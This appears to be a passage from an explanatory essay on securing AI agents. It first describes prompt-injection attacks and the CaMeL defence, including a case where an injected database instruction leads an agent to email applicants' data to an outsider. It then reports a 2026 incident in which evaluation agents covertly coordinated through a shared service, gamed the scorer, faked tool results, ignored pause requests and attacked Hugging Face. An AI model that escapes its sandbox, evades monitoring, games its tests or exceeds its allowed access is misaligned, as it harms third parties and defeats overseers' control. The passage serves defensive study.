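The privileged model receives this request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python with five steps: find the notes, extract the address, extract the document's name, fetch the document, and send it to the address.

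An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and stores them with tags that record their source and who may read them. It then gives the notes to the quarantined model and asks it for an email address. The answer must be formatted as an address, and the interpreter tags it as derived from the notes. The interpreter gets the document's name the same way and fetches the document, which has its own tags.

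Before sending an email, the interpreter checks the email policy. A policy might allow the message if the user already trusts the address, or if the recipient has permission to read the document. If the policy allows the message to Bob, the interpreter sends the document; otherwise, it can ask the user to approve the message.

Suppose someone adds a line to the notes asking the assistant to forward every file to a stranger. The line may influence the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools and can only return an address or a name. The program contains no step that forwards every file, and nothing in the notes can add one. But the notes do determine the values the program uses. If someone has replaced Bob's address, the program will try to send the requested document to the wrong person, and only the policy or the user can stop it.

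The strongest kind of coupling in the 1970s ranking was one module rewriting another's code, and prompt injection does roughly the same to an agent's plan. CaMeL removes this kind of coupling but leaves the weaker ones, in which one part passes another a value or a control flag.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity. Every run must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Outside data can select among the plan's existing branches but can't add new ones. For example, if the program sends a reminder whenever the notes mention a deadline, someone who edits the notes can trigger the reminder.

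The guarantee doesn't cover the values themselves. CaMeL protects those only as far as someone has written suitable policies.

CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which isn't true if the user has pasted in text from an attacker's website. It also assumes that the privileged model writes a program that does what the user wants, so it offers no protection if that model is misaligned. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) adds that CaMeL doesn't inspect its final answer. A summary could therefore repeat a malicious instruction to the user, who might follow it.

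Finally, the interpreter must track every dependence, and CaMeL's misses some. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL tags a value only when the program changes it, although a value left unchanged can also reveal a secret. CaMeL also retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks data. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of information, and repeated attempts can reveal more. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues built an agent in a language that has such a proof, and the agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on banking tasks.

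CaMeL applies its policies only when the program calls a tool. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL to check the program before it runs, which might catch a bad plan before the agent has done anything.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most evaluations use *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. It had 629 attack cases at first, and later versions have 949. The table gives GPT-4o results from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025). The tool filter lets the model choose its tools before it starts a task and disables the rest. The sanitiser is a language model that removes suspicious instructions from everything the tools return.

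| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack. Its task completion rate was 29 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's when there was no attack, and slightly higher under attack. It also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. A smaller, cheaper model could extract details such as an address, which is easier than planning, so part of the added cost may be avoidable.

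Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the published figures in the CaMeL row, and other estimates of CaMeL's usefulness vary widely. Tallam and Miller cite a completion rate of 67 per cent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version completed 29 of the 97 tasks, although none of the 629 attacks succeeded. Garby and colleagues found that switching policies on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL much slower than simple filters.

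The sanitiser does better on these numbers, but its zero means only that no attack in the benchmark worked, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues themselves consider those attacks weak. CaMeL's zero is backed by an argument that also covers untried attacks, as long as they aim to change the plan and the argument's assumptions are true.

The benchmark is also less informative about newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, without any defence, resisted every attack in their version of AgentDojo. They warn against reading this as immunity, because in a large public competition some attacks tailored to the models worked on every frontier model tested.

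### Simpler patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares six designs, including CaMeL. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
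| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Two models | The privileged model handles outside text only by name | Supply a wrong value |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a whole program in advance | Supply a wrong value or select a branch |
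| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

The first pattern is the safest and the least flexible. A customer-service agent with three possible actions is easy to secure, but it can handle only requests that those actions cover. The map-reduce pattern suits a task such as finding this month's invoices among many files. A malicious file can cause the agent to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent classifies the other files.

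Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while both the agent and its defences rely on current language models. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs, much as Drexler argues for bounded services, but they want to guard against outside attackers rather than the agent's own aims.

### When secure agents work together

A team of agents may be insecure even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents: an orchestrator, one that reads a database and one that sends messages. The user asked the team to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The orchestrator put the summary inside its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated the whole instruction as a trusted request. When the database contained a malicious instruction, the messaging agent's planner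 read it and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Each agent had kept to its own plan. The fault was in the interface, which carried instructions and data in the same message and dropped the record of where the data came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source has this weakness if agents can freely put tool results into the instructions they send.

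The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and data, which the planner can refer to only by name. The two travel in separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags as it passes between agents.

The experiments covered five models, with 949 attack cases each. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is about nine attacks out of 4,745, all on two older models, so the proof is better evidence for the second channel than the benchmark is. The experiments ran without policies, so they didn't test protection against wrong values.

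On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Models that plan better apparently lose less when they have to plan ahead.

### The price in flexibility

Fixing the plan in advance provides CaMeL's security, but it also caused most of the failed tasks. An ordinary agent can change its plan when it finds something unexpected, while a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches its planner wrote in advance. In some of the maintenance tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program above it continued as if the dates were correct.

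Much of this loss of usefulness doesn't show up in AgentDojo, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn*. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes and contain helpful instructions from outside, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness on these tasks. A low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

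Planning ahead is especially hard for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a branch for every situation it could anticipate, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. The average plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches in AgentDojo. The design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models.

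More branches also give an attacker more options. A misleading page can make the quarantined model misreport what is on the screen, which sends the program down a harmful branch that was already in the plan. Policies help little here because a click at a given point might log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm, but attacks could get past both checks.

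### The price in approvals

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date, and the user has to decide any case the policies don't settle. Willison expected in 2023 that people who had to approve every action would soon click "OK" without reading, and CaMeL's designers acknowledge the same problem. Even an attentive user may not be able to judge an action. The user in the example asked the assistant to look up Bob's address, perhaps because they didn't know it, so they might not recognise a false one.

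Tallam and Miller suggest matching the checks to the risk. Reading a calendar would need only a basic check of where the data came from, moving a file to a shared folder might need a quick confirmation, and irreversible actions would need full checks and stronger proof of the user's identity. Users would then be asked fewer questions and might read the remaining ones more carefully. But sending an email is irreversible, so the user would still have to decide whether the address in the notes was really Bob's.

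## The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Rules about which data may reach an agent's planner protect only the channels they cover. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a service it had provided for another purpose. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

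### Separate sandboxes, one shared service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to have no contact with the internet or the other agents. But agents sometimes needed to install software, so their sandboxes could all reach one internal package service. The service did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see traces of one another there and leave text for others to find. Like the shared data areas that worried Stevens and colleagues in the 1970s, it connected every sandbox to every other, although most agents had unrelated tasks.

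OpenAI had several chances to notice this before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another during training | |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Used the package service as a message board | Responders traced an alert to the board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
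| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, which also erased the board |
| 7–8 July | Started a new board | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated an alert, stopped the evaluation and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

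Rebuilding the service erased the messages but did not change what the model had learned. Within about a day of the restart, agents running an internal research model started a new board. This model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI had trained it while the earlier board was in use. OpenAI thinks that training had reinforced the habit of improvising such channels, and a sandbox cannot remove coupling that comes from shared training.

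### What passed between the agents

More than half of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests. Agents also passed on programs, login credentials and the results of failed experiments. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newcomer became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all work assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

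At first, the agents mostly looked for solutions to their own tasks, but by 10 July most messages were about ways to trick the test's automatic scorer. When one agent found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, hundreds of others left their projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent took part, though some only briefly.

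Some agents risked failing their own tasks by volunteering for experiments that could end their runs, to gather information for the others. Other agents pressed them to keep their promises. Agents also went ahead despite their own objections. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Contact between agents occasionally restrained them. One agent asked on the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes coordination breaking down at times, with agents ignoring requests to pause and blocking one another's work.

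Contact can't account for all of these changes, because the agents that found the board were not typical. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Many of the agents that found it were already stuck and looking for a way to cheat. The measures of influence used for teams of agents need a comparison that separates influence from existing differences between agents, and the incident doesn't provide one. But in their written reasoning, agents often gave a particular message as the reason they changed plans, which is good evidence that contact mattered.

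### Actions and motives

The investigators could observe messages, commands and written reasoning, but had to infer motives. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents wanted to find out how the scorer worked.

Part of the investigators' evidence comes from the written reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. A language model sorted these reasons, labeling 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30. This ranking is uncertain because the categories overlap heavily and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

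A stronger argument is that the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers more than a day before the attack, so stolen answers would have added little. They kept going because they expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how they found their answers, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

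Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get past automatic checks but rarely about how to deceive people. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. The lack of written plans to deceive people is only modestly reassuring, because the earlier experiments with hints showed that models don't always write down what influences them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained tool results that agents had faked, although all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

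### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI but could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI set the dates they covered, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. The data on the main board seem fairly complete, since the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. But some agents also communicated elsewhere. The investigation also excluded events before 26 June and OpenAI's safeguards and response, so the main source on OpenAI's conduct in those areas is OpenAI itself.

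The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the analysis. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues warn that it made errors they did not catch for some time, that it may have described the agents too favourably, and that they could not rule out deception. Drexler's case for using different critics applies here, because a model may share the blind spots of the agents it judges.

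According to The Decoder, METR would want a full investigation to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the causes. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow asked why serious accidents keep happening in some technologies despite careful design. He identified two properties that are dangerous together.

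One is complex interaction, in which parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see or quickly understand. It often arises when a part has more than one function. In one of Perrow's examples, a heater warms a tank of gas and also draws excess heat from a chemical reactor. If the heater fails, the tank gets too cold while the reactor overheats, and an operator may not realise the two problems have the same cause.

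The other is tight coupling, where a process has little slack. Its steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, operators can't pause it, and few substitutes are available when something fails. Perrow considered a nuclear power station both complex and tightly coupled, a dam tightly coupled but simple, and a university complex but loosely coupled. He argued that some serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties.

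Tight coupling in Perrow's sense differs from statistical dependence between parts. Suppose one agent always does what another tells it, but each instruction takes a week to arrive. The dependence is strong, but the coupling is loose because people have a week to intercept the instruction. A weak influence that acts within milliseconds may leave no time to intervene.

The two reports give clear evidence of complex interaction. The package service supplied software, had its own connection to the internet and became a meeting place. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to search for other routes, and large budgets gave them time. The warning signs were also hard to piece together. Responders knew about the board in June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know it existed or what it meant.

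There is much less evidence of tight coupling. The attack itself was fast, and the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. But OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation at any point without causing an accident, and it did pause its cyber evaluations after the outage. The first note appeared 60 days before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI had plenty of slack, but the staff who could have used it did not recognise the danger.

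Perrow's theory also doesn't account for components that, unlike a heater, search for new ways to connect to other parts of the system. The agents did this, and they rebuilt the board after losing it. Barriers between capable agents therefore have to withstand deliberate search as well as chance faults.

### Why checking agents one by one can fail

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent working alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A tester who watched a few dozen agents would probably see no escapes. If 1,200 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

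1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

Only one or two of the 1,200 agents would be expected to find the way out without communication, but a message board could let a single discovery help all of them.

Limits on each agent can fail for a similar reason. The agent that started the board could hand its notes to a successor, so its project outlasted its budget. Agents can also divide work so that one finds a credential, another tests it and a third uses it. A reviewer who saw only one agent's part might miss the larger plan. Tests that include no messages from other agents can't show how a model would respond to their requests.

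Still, many agents plainly acted outside their task, and some wrote this in their reasoning. OpenAI later ran an automatic reviewer on a sample of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Better monitoring of individual agents might therefore have stopped much of the attack, even if it missed the connections between them.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the package service from the research environment. It reports that it is tightening internet access and putting high-risk code behind two independent layers of network isolation. It is also restricting or replacing shared services that could provide a way around those barriers.

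OpenAI is extending its monitoring of written reasoning to training and evaluation, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. New response rules will also cover unauthorised coordination between agents, and OpenAI plans to train models to resist harmful messages from unverified channels.

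These measures address both of Perrow's conditions. Independent barriers make it less likely that one shared service will defeat them all, and the pause rule makes it more likely that staff will use the time they have. But Perrow warned that safety devices can add unexpected interactions. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That claim is hard to assess because OpenAI improved its monitoring already knowing about this incident.

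### What a single case leaves open

A single incident can't show how often isolation fails without knowing how many evaluations relied on similar barriers and how many of them contained unnoticed channels. This case came to light because the agents attacked another company. The 1,200 agents on the board, out of tens of thousands, don't give a failure rate either, since many of the others may have had the same access but no reason to look for it.

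It's also unclear whether a different structure would have prevented the attack. The agents ran on a model trained to persist and collaborate, and they had impossible tasks, large budgets, reduced safeguards and a shared package service. Without that service, they might have stayed isolated, or they might have found another channel, as some did when they exchanged files through outside services. In OpenAI's early tests after the incident, using the instructions and scaffold from its products could reduce the tendency to compromise systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. This suggests changes other than stronger isolation might also have helped.

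Researchers could test this by running similar groups of agents in a securely contained copy of the environment, varying whether the agents share a channel and whether their tasks are solvable. The interaction effect would show whether closing the channel matters less when every task has a solution. The incident can't show this because there was no comparable group without the shared channel.
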